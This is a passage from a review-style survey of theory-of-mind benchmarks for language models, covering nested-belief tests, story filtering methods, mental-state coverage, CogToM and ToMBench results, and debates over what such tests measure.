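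You and colleagues then checked how much nested reasoning the questions need. Suppose the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake and saw each other watching, that one event determines the answer, which is just where the cake is. The researchers shortened each question to its first name, then its first two names, and so on, and found the latest event that determined the answer to each version. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions had an average effective order of 2.07, and only three reached four.

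According to You and colleagues, the higher-order statements by Street and colleagues have a similar problem. Street and colleagues compared these with factual statements of equal grammatical complexity, so that long sentences alone couldn't explain a low score. But some of the stories state a nested belief outright, so a reader only has to find the sentence. Using a language model to label the events, You and colleagues found that none of the statements above the benchmark's third level needed a separate event for every belief. The high scores of GPT-4 and people at those levels are therefore weak evidence that either could handle deeply nested beliefs.

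In HopToM, a benchmark by You and colleagues, every nested belief in a question depends on a different event. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 92.0% on first-order questions and 32.5% on fourth-order questions when it answered directly. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same year, fell from 69.5% to 16.0%. With reasoning switched on, the four leading models in the study averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions about the prose versions of the stories.

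People found these questions very hard too. In a small pilot with three stories, they scored 6.7% at fourth order, compared with 41.7% on control questions that allowed simpler solutions. They couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas the models had access to the text. The result reflects the limits of memory more than whether people understand each other.

### Tracking events and tracking beliefs

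A wrong answer about a belief may simply mean that the model lost track of the story. Getachew and Saparov used StorySim to separate the two problems. In their second-order stories, Bob and Charlie are in a room with Alice when she leaves for another room. Charlie later meets Alice again without Bob, and Alice then moves once more on her own. The researchers compared three questions:

| Type | Question |
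|---|---|
| Belief | Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is? |
| Event, people | When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go? |
| Event, objects | The same question about objects that somebody outside the story moves around |

The questions have matching answers, because Bob last saw Charlie and Alice together when Alice left. Getachew and Saparov gave each model 100 stories with 100 events each, and every model did far worse on the belief questions than on the questions about events. The GPT and Qwen 3.5 models did almost equally well whether the events involved people or objects, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did better with objects. So questions about what people think are harder for these models, even though stories about people generally aren't.

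The questions are not perfectly matched, though. The event question specifies which moment to look for, while the belief question requires the model to first work out that this moment matters, which is arguably the part that requires theory of mind. The comparison is also somewhat noisy, since GPT-5.4 apparently got the belief question right for 10 of the 19 stories where it missed the event question, although the belief depends on that event.

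The models also failed for different reasons. On the second-order questions, GPT-4 often replied that there was not enough information, while DeepSeek R1 often ran out of space. In one example, R1 went through the story event by event, went back to check whether Georgia had left a room, and never reached an answer. This looks more like a problem with length, though it is scored as a failure of theory of mind. When o3-mini, a small reasoning model, was wrong, it usually named the first room where the characters had met.

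Adding characters did not by itself make the task harder. When stories had more characters but still 100 events, GPT-4 and R1 did about equally well on first-order belief questions. There was also no sign that models favoured the most recent location.

### Filtering the story

If a model fails because it mixes up what the reader knows with what a character knows, removing the extra information should help. In SimToM, a method that Alex Wilf and colleagues published in 2024, the model cuts the story down to the events the character knows about, then answers from the shortened version. In the kitchen story, Sally's version ends with the milk in the fridge, so the model no longer has to ignore the pantry. A related method, PercepToM, has the model work out who perceived each event before filtering the story.

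Lei and colleagues compared SimToM with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The first score in each cell is without filtering and the second is with it.

| Model | Hi-ToM | FANToM, belief questions | BigToM, perception to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% → 89.8% | 88.0% → 93.2% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% → 91.3% | 83.0% → 85.5% | 98.8% → 98.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% → 90.8% | 81.5% → 86.1% | 96.3% → 94.8% |
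| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0% → 83.8% | 68.8% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 88.0% |

Filtering helped every model on FANToM's long conversations but didn't help on BigToM's short stories, probably because they contain little to remove and a model may cut a sentence needed to answer the question.

For nested beliefs, one round of filtering is not enough, because Charlotte may be wrong about what Jack knows. Lei and colleagues therefore had the model build Charlotte's version of events, then Jack's version within Charlotte's, and so on. With this method, which they call RecToM, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on their Hi-ToM questions. Other models made few errors, mostly by misjudging who had observed what. On FANToM, for instance, models sometimes assumed that a character who heard only the end of a conversation had heard all of it. The method did much worse on HopToM, where GPT-6 Sol scored 61.0% with it in tests by You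 and colleagues.

You et al. gave part of the work to an ordinary program. The model writes down who witnessed each event and who knew that they had witnessed it, and the program looks up the answer. This raised average accuracy on fourth-order questions to 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best of the other methods. When the models looked up the answers themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 still did nearly as well, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash got only about a third right. On a set of 90 questions, the program scored 73.1% with the models' records and 100% with correct ones, so the remaining errors came from the models' mistakes about who saw what and who knew about it.

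### Which gaps belong to theory of mind?

The gap between awareness and behaviour on SimpleToM is the clearest case. Its stories have two sentences and one or two characters, so length and memory can't explain why a model recognises that Mary is unaware of the mould and then predicts that she will complain about it. Predicting what someone will do from what they believe is a central part of theory of mind. The word "reasonable" may cause some of the further drop on judgement questions.

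BigToM's stories are also short. Missing information explains some, but not all, of GPT-4's gap there, because a sentence about Mei's initial belief shouldn't have changed GPT-4's answers so much.

Scores fall on Hi-ToM for several reasons, including conflicting answer keys and having to remember who left when. A low fourth-order score is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason about other minds. On StorySim, length probably explains R1's unfinished answers, but it alone can't explain why models do worse on belief questions than on event questions about the same 100 events. Adding characters made little difference on StorySim, though it could matter more when the question itself involves four or five characters.

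## Which mental states a benchmark covers

Nearly all the questions discussed so far are about beliefs, or about what people do because of their beliefs. But people also attribute desires, intentions and emotions to each other, and a model could be good at inferring one of these and bad at another.

### The seven categories of ATOMS

The Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS) classification comes from child psychology. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) found 220 tests that researchers had used with children under six, drawn from 830 studies. They sorted what the tests measured into seven categories and 39 narrower abilities.

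The table gives a simplified example for each category. The salt example comes from *ToMBench* (2024), by Chen, Wu and colleagues, and the others come from CogToM, by Tong and colleagues.

| Category | Story and question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | David has spilled whiskey on his forehead. A flight attendant, who only sees him wiping it, offers to turn on the air conditioning. Why? | The attendant thinks David is hot |
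| Desires | Luna wants hotpot for her birthday and her twin, Lluvia, wants steamed fish. How will Lluvia feel if they go for hotpot? | Disappointed |
| Intentions | Kazuha swings a sword at some bamboo, misses, and scratches a cat. How could you do what he was trying to do? | Cut the bamboo with an axe |
| Emotions | A teacher reads out Yifan's mistakes, the class laughs, and Yifan forces a smile. What does he really feel? | Sadness |
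| Knowledge | You are telling a pen pal at the equator about a snowman you built. How should you mention snow? | Explain what it is |
| Percepts (what someone sees, hears or otherwise senses) | A die has a sun on one face and a snowflake on the opposite face. You see the sun. What does the person facing you see? | The snowflake |
| Non-literal communication | Someone puts too much salt in the food, and another person mocks him. Why does the other person say that? | To be sarcastic |

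The categories overlap. The question about the twins is about a feeling, but Tong and colleagues count it as a question about desires, because the feeling follows from what Lluvia wants. In another CogToM story, a mother tells her son that his room is like a pigsty. Tong and colleagues classify the question about her remark under intentions, although the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues includes figurative language in non-literal communication. So a model's score for "intentions" depends partly on how the researchers classified questions like this one.

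### Mostly beliefs

The survey lists which of the seven states each of 13 benchmarks covers:

| Mental state | Benchmarks that cover it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | 13 |
| Intentions | 5 |
| Desires | 4 |
| Percepts | 3 |
| Emotions | 2 |
| Knowledge | 2 |
| Non-literal communication | 1 |

Five of the benchmarks, including ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM, cover only beliefs. Only ToMBench covers non-literal communication. The survey concentrates on benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 and leaves out some broader sets of tests, such as the five that Strachan's team used, so the field as a whole is a little less skewed toward beliefs than the table suggests. AI researchers probably inherited the imbalance along with the tests, since Beaudoin and colleagues describe the same preference for false-belief tasks in research on children.

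Counts like these also don't show how thoroughly a benchmark tests a state. BigToM counts as covering desires because its stories mention what the character wants, but its questions are about beliefs and actions. Researchers may also disagree about which states a benchmark covers. Chen and colleagues list OpenToM as covering beliefs, intentions and emotions, while Tong and colleagues list beliefs, emotions, percepts and knowledge, but not intentions.

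### Three broader benchmarks

In the usual Sally–Anne story, nobody explains why Anne moves the marble. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives its characters tastes, personality traits and reasons for what they do. In one story, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it. Amy is considerate, so she puts the duck in her backpack to keep it away from him. Sam sees her do it, and the model has to say what he thinks of her action.

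The reader knows that Amy means well, but Sam only sees her take his favourite toy, so his attitude should be negative. A model that had learned to predict good reactions to considerate people would get this wrong. Xu and colleagues gave characters false beliefs about each other's tastes partly to detect this shortcut.

They concluded that the models of 2023 did well on some questions about the physical world but fell short on the characters' psychological states. The physical questions were not easy either, at least without special prompting. When GPT-4-Turbo had to say whether a character thought the object was still in its original place, it scored 64%, whereas the human annotators' answers matched 99% of the time. (Both figures are F1 scores.)

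EPITOME, which Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Ben Bergen published in 2023, compares people and models on experimental tests. Tong and colleagues count 13 of 36 narrower abilities in it, with at least one in every category except percepts. It covers five of the six abilities in non-literal communication, its strongest category, but only one of the nine in emotions. The ToMBench researchers mention that models did poorly on its questions about what people infer from words like "some".

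ToMBench is based on eight established psychological tasks. These cover only 19 of the 31 abilities it tests, so it adds questions for the other 12, bringing the total to 2,860 questions. It leaves out percepts because tests of them rely on pictures.

GPT-4 scored ten points below people on the eight tasks, and 16 points below them under all-correct scoring. One of its worst results was on questions about pretend play. In one of these, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down to the ground. Asked what Tinklo might be imitating, the model should answer another robot picking something up, not a flower, because Tinklo doesn't know about flowers. People got 93% of the pretend-play questions right in Chinese, while two versions of GPT-4 got 3% and 27% right in English.

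The story also mentions that Tinklo's movements resemble flowers in the wind and people smelling flowers. These comparisons hint strongly at the wrong answer, much as the word "confusingly" does in the story about the hard drive. People mostly ignored the hint, so the failure is real, but it may come more from difficulty resisting a suggestion than from difficulty understanding what others know.

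### The same answers, different averages

A model's average depends on how many questions the benchmark has from each category. The table starts with the scores of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the English ToMBench, then combines them in four different proportions.

| Category | GPT-4's score | Equal shares | ToMBench's share of questions | Half on beliefs | Half on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
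| Beliefs | 82.8% | 1/6 | 31% | 50% | 10% |
| Non-literal communication | 84.0% | 1/6 | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Intentions | 84.7% | 1/6 | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Emotions | 75.7% | 1/6 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Desires | 69.7% | 1/6 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Knowledge | 52.1% | 1/6 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **GPT-4's average** | | **74.8%** | **78.4%** | **78.0%** | **65.7%** |

For example, the last average is 0.5 × 52.1 plus 0.1 × the sum of the other five scores. GPT-4's score on each kind of question is the same in all four columns, but its average varies by almost 13 points. ToMBench reports the average with equal shares, 74.8%.

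The gap between GPT-4 and people also depends on the ability tested. The human participants, who took the test in Chinese, scored 5 points higher than GPT-4 on non-literal communication and 30 points higher on knowledge. A benchmark made up only of sarcasm and white lies would therefore have put GPT-4 much closer to human level than one about who knows what.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on which mental states a benchmark covers. On the Chinese version, the June 2023 GPT-4 model averaged 74.7% and the November model averaged 72.6%. But the November model scored slightly higher on both beliefs and knowledge, so it would have ranked higher on a benchmark with only those two categories.

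The right mix of mental states depends on what the score is for. A company building a tutoring program may care most about how well a model infers what students know, while one building a companion chatbot may care more about emotions. Separate scores for each category let readers choose their own weights, but tasks within a category can differ as much as tasks from different categories.

### CogToM's 46 tasks

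CogToM is the broadest of these benchmarks, with 8,513 questions of 46 types, in Chinese and English. It tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Each model saw every question five times, with the four options in different orders, and had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning.

Scores for emotions, desires and non-literal communication were mostly between 80% and 95%. Scores for beliefs and knowledge varied widely from model to model. The median score for percepts was only about 20%.

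Easy questions may partly explain the high scores for emotions. Beaudoin and colleagues distinguish theory of mind from a simpler ability to link situations with feelings. Anyone who sees people dressed in black at a cemetery can guess that they are sad, without thinking about any particular person's mind. Some of CogToM's questions seem to need little more than this simpler ability. In one, a boy sees his class's little dog and jumps up and down with smiling eyes. The model has to say why, and the most plausible wrong answer is that he suddenly felt unwell.

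An average score can hide a lot about how models handle desires. The models averaged about 95% on the "multiple desires" task. In its sample story, Tom finds some money and starts thinking about how to spend it, then stops to help his aunt pick apples. The model has to infer that he will go to the shop afterwards.

In the "yummy-yucky" task, Ayaka tastes a carrot, some broccoli and a cookie, and likes only the broccoli. She then asks you for a little more. You love cookies and dislike broccoli, but the correct answer is to give her broccoli. The average score was about 60%. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, scored about 65%, compared with nearly 100% on the first task. Llama-2-7B scored below 20%.

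The second task is harder in one way, because the reader's own taste conflicts with Ayaka's, while nothing in Tom's story conflicts with what Tom wants. A model that handed over the cookies would make the same kind of mistake as the pantry program. It would rely on its own preference, just as the program relied on the real location of the milk.

Tong and colleagues also arranged several tasks in the order children learn them, from yummy-yucky to hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, did almost the opposite of what a child would, scoring 5% on yummy-yucky and 71% on hidden emotions. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which is about how people's knowledge and actions depend on what they see.

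The researchers take this as a sign that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. That could be true, but the order alone is weak evidence for it. Children learn about hidden emotions late partly because they need experience of embarrassment and politeness. A language model has read about both at length, so it would not be surprising if it learned in a different order even if it did reason about minds.

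### Perspective-taking or spatial reasoning?

The two tasks in CogToM's percept category are unlike the perception questions in BigToM or SimpleToM, which ask whether someone noticed an event. The first task describes a die whose faces, from one to six, show a sun, moon, stars, clouds, umbrella and snowflake, and says that opposite faces sum to seven. The sun is on face one, so the person looking at the opposite side sees the snowflake on face six.

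In the second task, you look at four objects on a square table, with people standing on the other three sides:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Far row | water bottle | apple |
| Near row | pencil | mouse |

Xiao Zhou is on your left. The bottle and the pencil are nearest to him, and the side of the table farthest from you is on his left. From left to right, he sees the bottle and the pencil in his near row, and the apple and the mouse in his far row.

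Both tasks require the reader to realise that other people see things differently, but that step is easy. The remaining work is subtraction in one task and rotating the viewpoint by 90 degrees in the other. If a camera replaced Xiao Zhou, the answer would be the same, but nobody would call the question a test of theory of mind.

Tong and colleagues took this category from ATOMS, which includes visual perspective-taking that needs "complex mental rotation". The label "percepts" is misleading, though, because a reader could take the 20% to mean that models can't tell who has seen what.

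The models probably did worse because they weren't allowed to reason before answering with a letter. Most people would need a moment to rotate the table in their heads, and some would draw it.

The four options in the table task are the views from the four sides, so the wrong answers could help to separate the two explanations. A model that chose your own view would have ignored where Xiao Zhou is standing, a failure of perspective-taking. If it chose the view from the right, it would have taken his position into account but turned the table the wrong way. Since the median score was below chance, the models must have chosen some wrong options more often than others.

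Newer models do much better on other percept questions. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on illustrated stories that cover all seven ATOMS categories. It had the models answer in their own words and used an all-correct score. When the text contained all the necessary information, GPT-5.4 got every percept story right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 86%, compared with 88% for people. When answering required the pictures, the scores fell to 54% for GPT-5.4, 61% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 69% for people.

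The text-only percept set was small, apparently 21 stories, but the contrast is large. It suggests that these models can usually work out what someone perceives if the story describes the scene clearly, and that much of their difficulty is in extracting the layout.

Misreading the pictures may not fully explain the models' errors. In one picture story, a small cookie is on a counter, a medium one is on a table and a large one is on a high shelf. Marie asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones, so he packs the medium one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that he packed the large one. When the researchers told them he had packed the medium one and asked why, the models suggested that the large one might be too big for a snack. They may have misread the picture, but even after this hint they didn't consider what he could see.

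GPT-5.1's 62% on the See-Know task also needs an explanation other than mental rotation, because the task tests seeing and knowing and has no dice or tables to rotate. But GPT-5.4 answered nearly all of BigToM's questions about perception and belief correctly, so either the newer model has improved or the See-Know questions are hard for some other reason.

### Why full coverage is hard

Benchmarks often test beliefs, partly because the answers are easy to mark. If Sally didn't see the milk being moved out of the fridge, she thinks it is still there. Questions about emotions and intentions often have several reasonable answers. In one CogToM story, Zhiwei and Xiaolan are planning a trip when Zhiwei notices Mingda, who isn't invited, listening behind them. He glances at Xiaolan, who shakes her head and goes back to the travel guide. The question is what Zhiwei will do next. According to the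 answer key, he will suggest that they move somewhere else, but another option, that he ignores Mingda and carries on planning, fits Xiaolan's reaction at least as well.

On that type of question, the two human annotators chose the same answer 77% of the time before the researchers revised the questions. The annotators always agreed on the yummy-yucky task.

Researchers can avoid disputes over the right answer by writing clearer stories, but clearer stories are usually easier. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes are subjective, so they made the contrast as sharp as possible, as when Amy takes the toy that Sam loves. Tong and colleagues revised their questions about moral emotions to fit generally accepted moral standards, and their annotators then agreed on every one. The high scores for emotions may partly reflect this selection, since models can often answer undisputed questions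 by following a familiar pattern.

Written stories also leave out faces and voices. In the story about Yifan, a real onlooker would have to notice that his smile was forced. Readers don't have to make this observation, the hardest one, because they read that he "squeezed out a smile". Tong and colleagues acknowledge that converting visual tests to text makes them less realistic. Adding pictures doesn't necessarily restore what is missing. In CoMMET, adding them to stories that were already complete changed the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 by less than one point.

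Some answers depend on local customs. OpenToM asks whether a duck is less accessible to Sam once it is in Amy's backpack. The expected answer is yes, because people shouldn't take things from someone else's bag without permission, but a family that shares everything might answer no. In a CogToM question, Xiaogang smells a dish of fried ginger with his eyes covered, and the correct answer is that he thinks it is ginger cola. That answer makes sense only to someone who knows that ginger cola is a more common product than sugared ginger shreds.

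ToMBench gives less weight to cultural differences. Its human baseline for both languages comes only from native Chinese speakers, and it cites a study that found no significant difference between native English and Chinese speakers on theory-of-mind tasks. That finding is reassuring for tasks like Sally–Anne, but it is less clear that it extends to flattery or table manners.

Finally, nobody knows where the list should end. Beaudoin and colleagues built ATOMS from existing tests for small children, so it reflects what psychologists had thought to measure by 2019. ToMBench uses 31 of its abilities and CogToM has 36. CogToM also has tasks on flattery and jealousy that its creators designed. CoMMET includes moral reasoning, which Beaudoin and colleagues had excluded as a more complex skill. The 2025 survey mentions a list of 127 tests for children up to age 12 that researchers could still adapt,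 and adults presumably have abilities that none of those tests cover.

### A computation instead of a catalogue

One reply is that a complete list is unnecessary, because mental states work together. People act to get what they want, given what they believe. Anyone who can predict actions from beliefs and desires can also use Bayes' rule to reason backwards from an action, as in the example of Mei's dive. Researchers call this inverse planning:

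P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

A combination of belief and desire explains an action well if the combination was likely to begin with and would have made the action likely. Suppose Sally opens the pantry. If we know she wants milk, she probably thinks the milk is there. If we know she thinks the milk is in the fridge and the bread is in the pantry, she probably wants bread. The same calculation gives us a belief in the first case and a desire in the second. On this view, researchers should test whether a model can do the calculation with many different inputs, instead of writing a separate test for each mental state.

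The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a program, BIP-ALM, that works this way. It takes possible beliefs and goals from the answer options, and a language model estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each. BIP-ALM did better than other methods on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of videos and text about someone looking for things at home.

The approach can extend beyond beliefs and goals. Xu and colleagues drew a small causal network for the story about the duck. In the network, Sam's attitude depends on his own taste and on what Amy does, but not on her motives, because he can't observe them. The network explains why Sam should be annoyed even though Amy is being kind.

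So far, though, the evidence comes from narrow cases. MMToM-QA has one character who searches for household objects, and BIP-ALM can only choose among answers it is given. To handle sarcasm, BIP-ALM would need to estimate how likely someone is to say the opposite of what they mean, which depends on the speaker, the listener and their culture. A computational account could shorten the catalogue considerably, but researchers would still have to supply that social knowledge and test whether models have it. They would also need to find out whether a model performs the calculation or reaches the same answers in another way.

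## Disagreement over what a test should measure

Researchers can accept the same scores and still disagree about whether a model has theory of mind. Some use the term for the ability to give the right answers about other people's minds. Others use it for a particular way of working out those answers, which scores on stories measure only indirectly.

### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think this ambiguity is a major reason why published conclusions conflict. A researcher who claims that a model "has" theory of mind may mean one of three things:

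- The model gives the same answers as people about what others think and want.
- It reaches those answers by the same computation as people, whatever that is.
- It uses the same computation, and that computation applies a theory of how mental states cause actions, run backwards as in inverse planning.

Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence for the first leaves the other two open.

Their analogy is the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on a child's forehead and show the child a mirror. If the child reaches for their own forehead, the researchers conclude that the child recognises the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything. The test can still be useful for children, because nobody has reason to think that they follow the robot's rule. Similarly,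 the Sally–Anne test may measure theory of mind well in children but poorly in language models.

Hu and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models comes from testing whether they match people's answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from tests, such as altered stories, that look for signs that models compute their answers differently from people. Both sides could then be right. This explanation fits the disagreement between Kosinski and Ullman well, but some other results less well. GPT-3 scored 60% on ToMi and GPT-4 scored low on FANToM, both on questions that people mostly get right, so those models failed even to match people's answers.

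Hu and colleagues would rather test the computation behind a model's answers than catalogue its behaviours. But researchers who use altered stories also see only answers, and have to infer the computation from the pattern of those answers. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this strategy, but researchers have to think of the strategy before they can test for it.

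Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Hu and colleagues cite work by Jamali and others, who found that this activity carries information about whether a belief is true or false. The model may not use that information when it answers, though, and researchers still have to decide what would count as representing a belief.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has settled which computation people use. They may reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in Sally's position and see what they would do, or link what they observe directly to a mental state without thinking about causes. Hu and colleagues don't commit to any of these accounts. People may well use all three, just as most adults remember 7 × 8 but have to work out 213 × 261. If so, there would be more than one computation to test for in a model.

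### Apples, oranges and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by comparing a model with itself. The study tested whether GPT-4o's answers could come from a single theory, human or not, of how mental states cause behaviour. Such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically (coherence), work in different situations (abstraction), and make predictions about actions that fit its inferences about mental states (consistency).

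To test coherence, the researchers described a character, Jason, who stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and tastes. The researchers compared its predictions with those of six rule-based programs. One program took beliefs, desires and effort into account, and the other five each left out at least one of these.

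GPT-4o's answers agreed best with those of the full program, but the test was fairly easy. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he thinks that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so a program that always answered "box" would agree with the full program 85% of the time. GPT-4o came closer to the full program than to the one that always answered "box", and in some cases it correctly predicted that Jason would go to the basket.

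The researchers tested abstractness by moving the problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Each may be action, romance or both. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so answers based on a single theory should match across the two settings. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

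| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| The character's beliefs, given the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| The character's desires, given the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |

Only the inferences about beliefs matched well. The correlation for actions makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because "box" is so often the right answer. If GPT-4o had always chosen the right container but had picked the later film in only 9 of the 36 cases that call for it, its choices in the two settings would match 89% of the time but correlate at only about 0.47. That would still be a failure, because the character's beliefs and tastes change the answer only in those 36 cases.

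The two settings may not be equivalent. Many people would walk 50 steps for an orange but wouldn't wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. The researchers suspect that replacing effort with time lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the full program.

The consistency test compares GPT-4o's inferences with its predictions in the same setting. If GPT-4o reads what Jason believed and that he walked to the basket, it should infer preferences that would have led it to predict that walk. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. In a more lenient check, they added each inferred mental state to the story and tested whether GPT-4o now predicted the action. It fell short on both checks in both settings.

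Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with rules and with each other. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind, because a causal model should have produced nearly perfect agreement. The results are evidence against a single, tidy theory inside GPT-4o, but it is less clear that people have one. The study did not compare GPT-4o's answers with people's answers to the same questions, and people who relied partly on learned associations might also fall short of nearly perfect agreement.

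The evidence also comes from one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers tested that November. The paper's earlier title, *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2025), applied the claim to language models in general. The newer title fits the evidence better, although the researchers still expect other models to perform similarly.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

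Others think the usual tests leave out what theory of mind is for. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ability to predict what others will do (literal theory of mind) from the ability to adapt to them (functional theory of mind). In their example, as described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone who notices that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock will predict rock and play paper, but a language model may predict rock and then play scissors.

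In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, a model could predict every move correctly but still win only about a third of its games if it chose its own moves at random. We rarely worry about such a gap in people, because we expect someone who knows what is coming to act on it. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers have carried this expectation over to language models without checking it. In their experiments, many open models predicted their partners well but had trouble adapting to them, even when the partners followed very simple strategies. Models showed a similar gap on SimpleToM, where they recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould but often failed to use this to predict her behaviour.

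Rock-paper-scissors is an odd test of theory of mind, though. A program could predict an opponent who always plays rock by counting past moves, without attributing any beliefs or desires, and a model that predicts rock and then plays scissors may just be bad at the game. This objection doesn't undermine the argument against story questions, which is about whether a model that can answer correctly will act accordingly.

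Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game in which players do have to consider what their partner knows. Two models, each with a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. For a gardener and a chef, the words might be "spade", "oven", "herb" and "house". The best choice depends on who knows what, and both players have this information:

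| What the players know | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | "herb", which suits both |
| Only the gardener knows the other's profession | "oven", because the chef can't aim for anything to do with gardening |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "house", which has nothing to do with either |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. It struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other 13 models succeeded only 20–30% of the time in the second condition, compared with the 6% expected if both players chose at random. The better-informed player often failed to account for what the other didn't know.

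The researchers conclude that only frontier models can handle the game, but most of the other models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, so it may have recognised the intended associations more easily. The results are fairly imprecise because there were only ten scenarios.

### Making someone believe something

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models move people and objects to make a character hold a particular belief, whereas the usual false-belief test asks what a character believes. In one example from the instructions for human participants, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

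Of the study's 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the false-belief tasks and people about 55%. The researchers also made a question version of each task for the models, using a story that reached the same goal. A model passed only if it answered every question about that story correctly. The table gives the results for the four leading models, all from 2025.

| Model | Passed the questions | Achieved the goal | Achieved it after passing the questions | Achieved it after failing the questions |
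|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst at achieving the goals, while GPT-5 did the reverse. GPT-5 achieved 73% of the goals whose questions it had failed, so its wrong answers poorly predicted which goals it would miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers predicted this better.

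Answering was easier than acting for three of these models, as one might expect. Slater and colleagues suggest that training to act as an agent may have helped GPT-5 in the acting version. The set-up may have helped too. An agent can choose the simplest plan it can think of, whereas the question version presents a finished story. The researchers also allowed a fixed amount of reasoning per step, so a model that took many steps could reason for longer in total.

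Riemer and colleagues' results suggest that questions can overstate how well a model uses what it knows about others, and GPT-5's results suggest that questions can also understate it.

The comparison with people is less direct. The 40 participants were recruited online, had passed two practice tasks, and dragged people and objects around a picture instead of typing commands. Slater and colleagues added the picture because people did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so GPT-5's lead would probably have been larger if people had used the same format as the models. They also report that GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation was about 4 points for GPT-5 and 2 for people, but with 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

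GPT-5's success also doesn't settle the argument about computation. Characters in these tasks see everything that happens in their room and always go where they are told, so a conventional program could find a plan by searching through the possible moves. Slater and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether GPT-5 and people use similar processes.

### Do the tests agree in people?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. One check is convergent validity, the agreement between different tests meant to measure the same ability. If theory of mind is one ability, people who do well on one test of it should tend to do well on others.

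*The theory of mind construct in adulthood* gives a reason to expect tests of perception, belief, desire and emotion to draw on the same set of connected ideas. When someone looks for an object in the wrong place, what she saw explains her belief, and her belief and desire explain where she looks and why she is disappointed.

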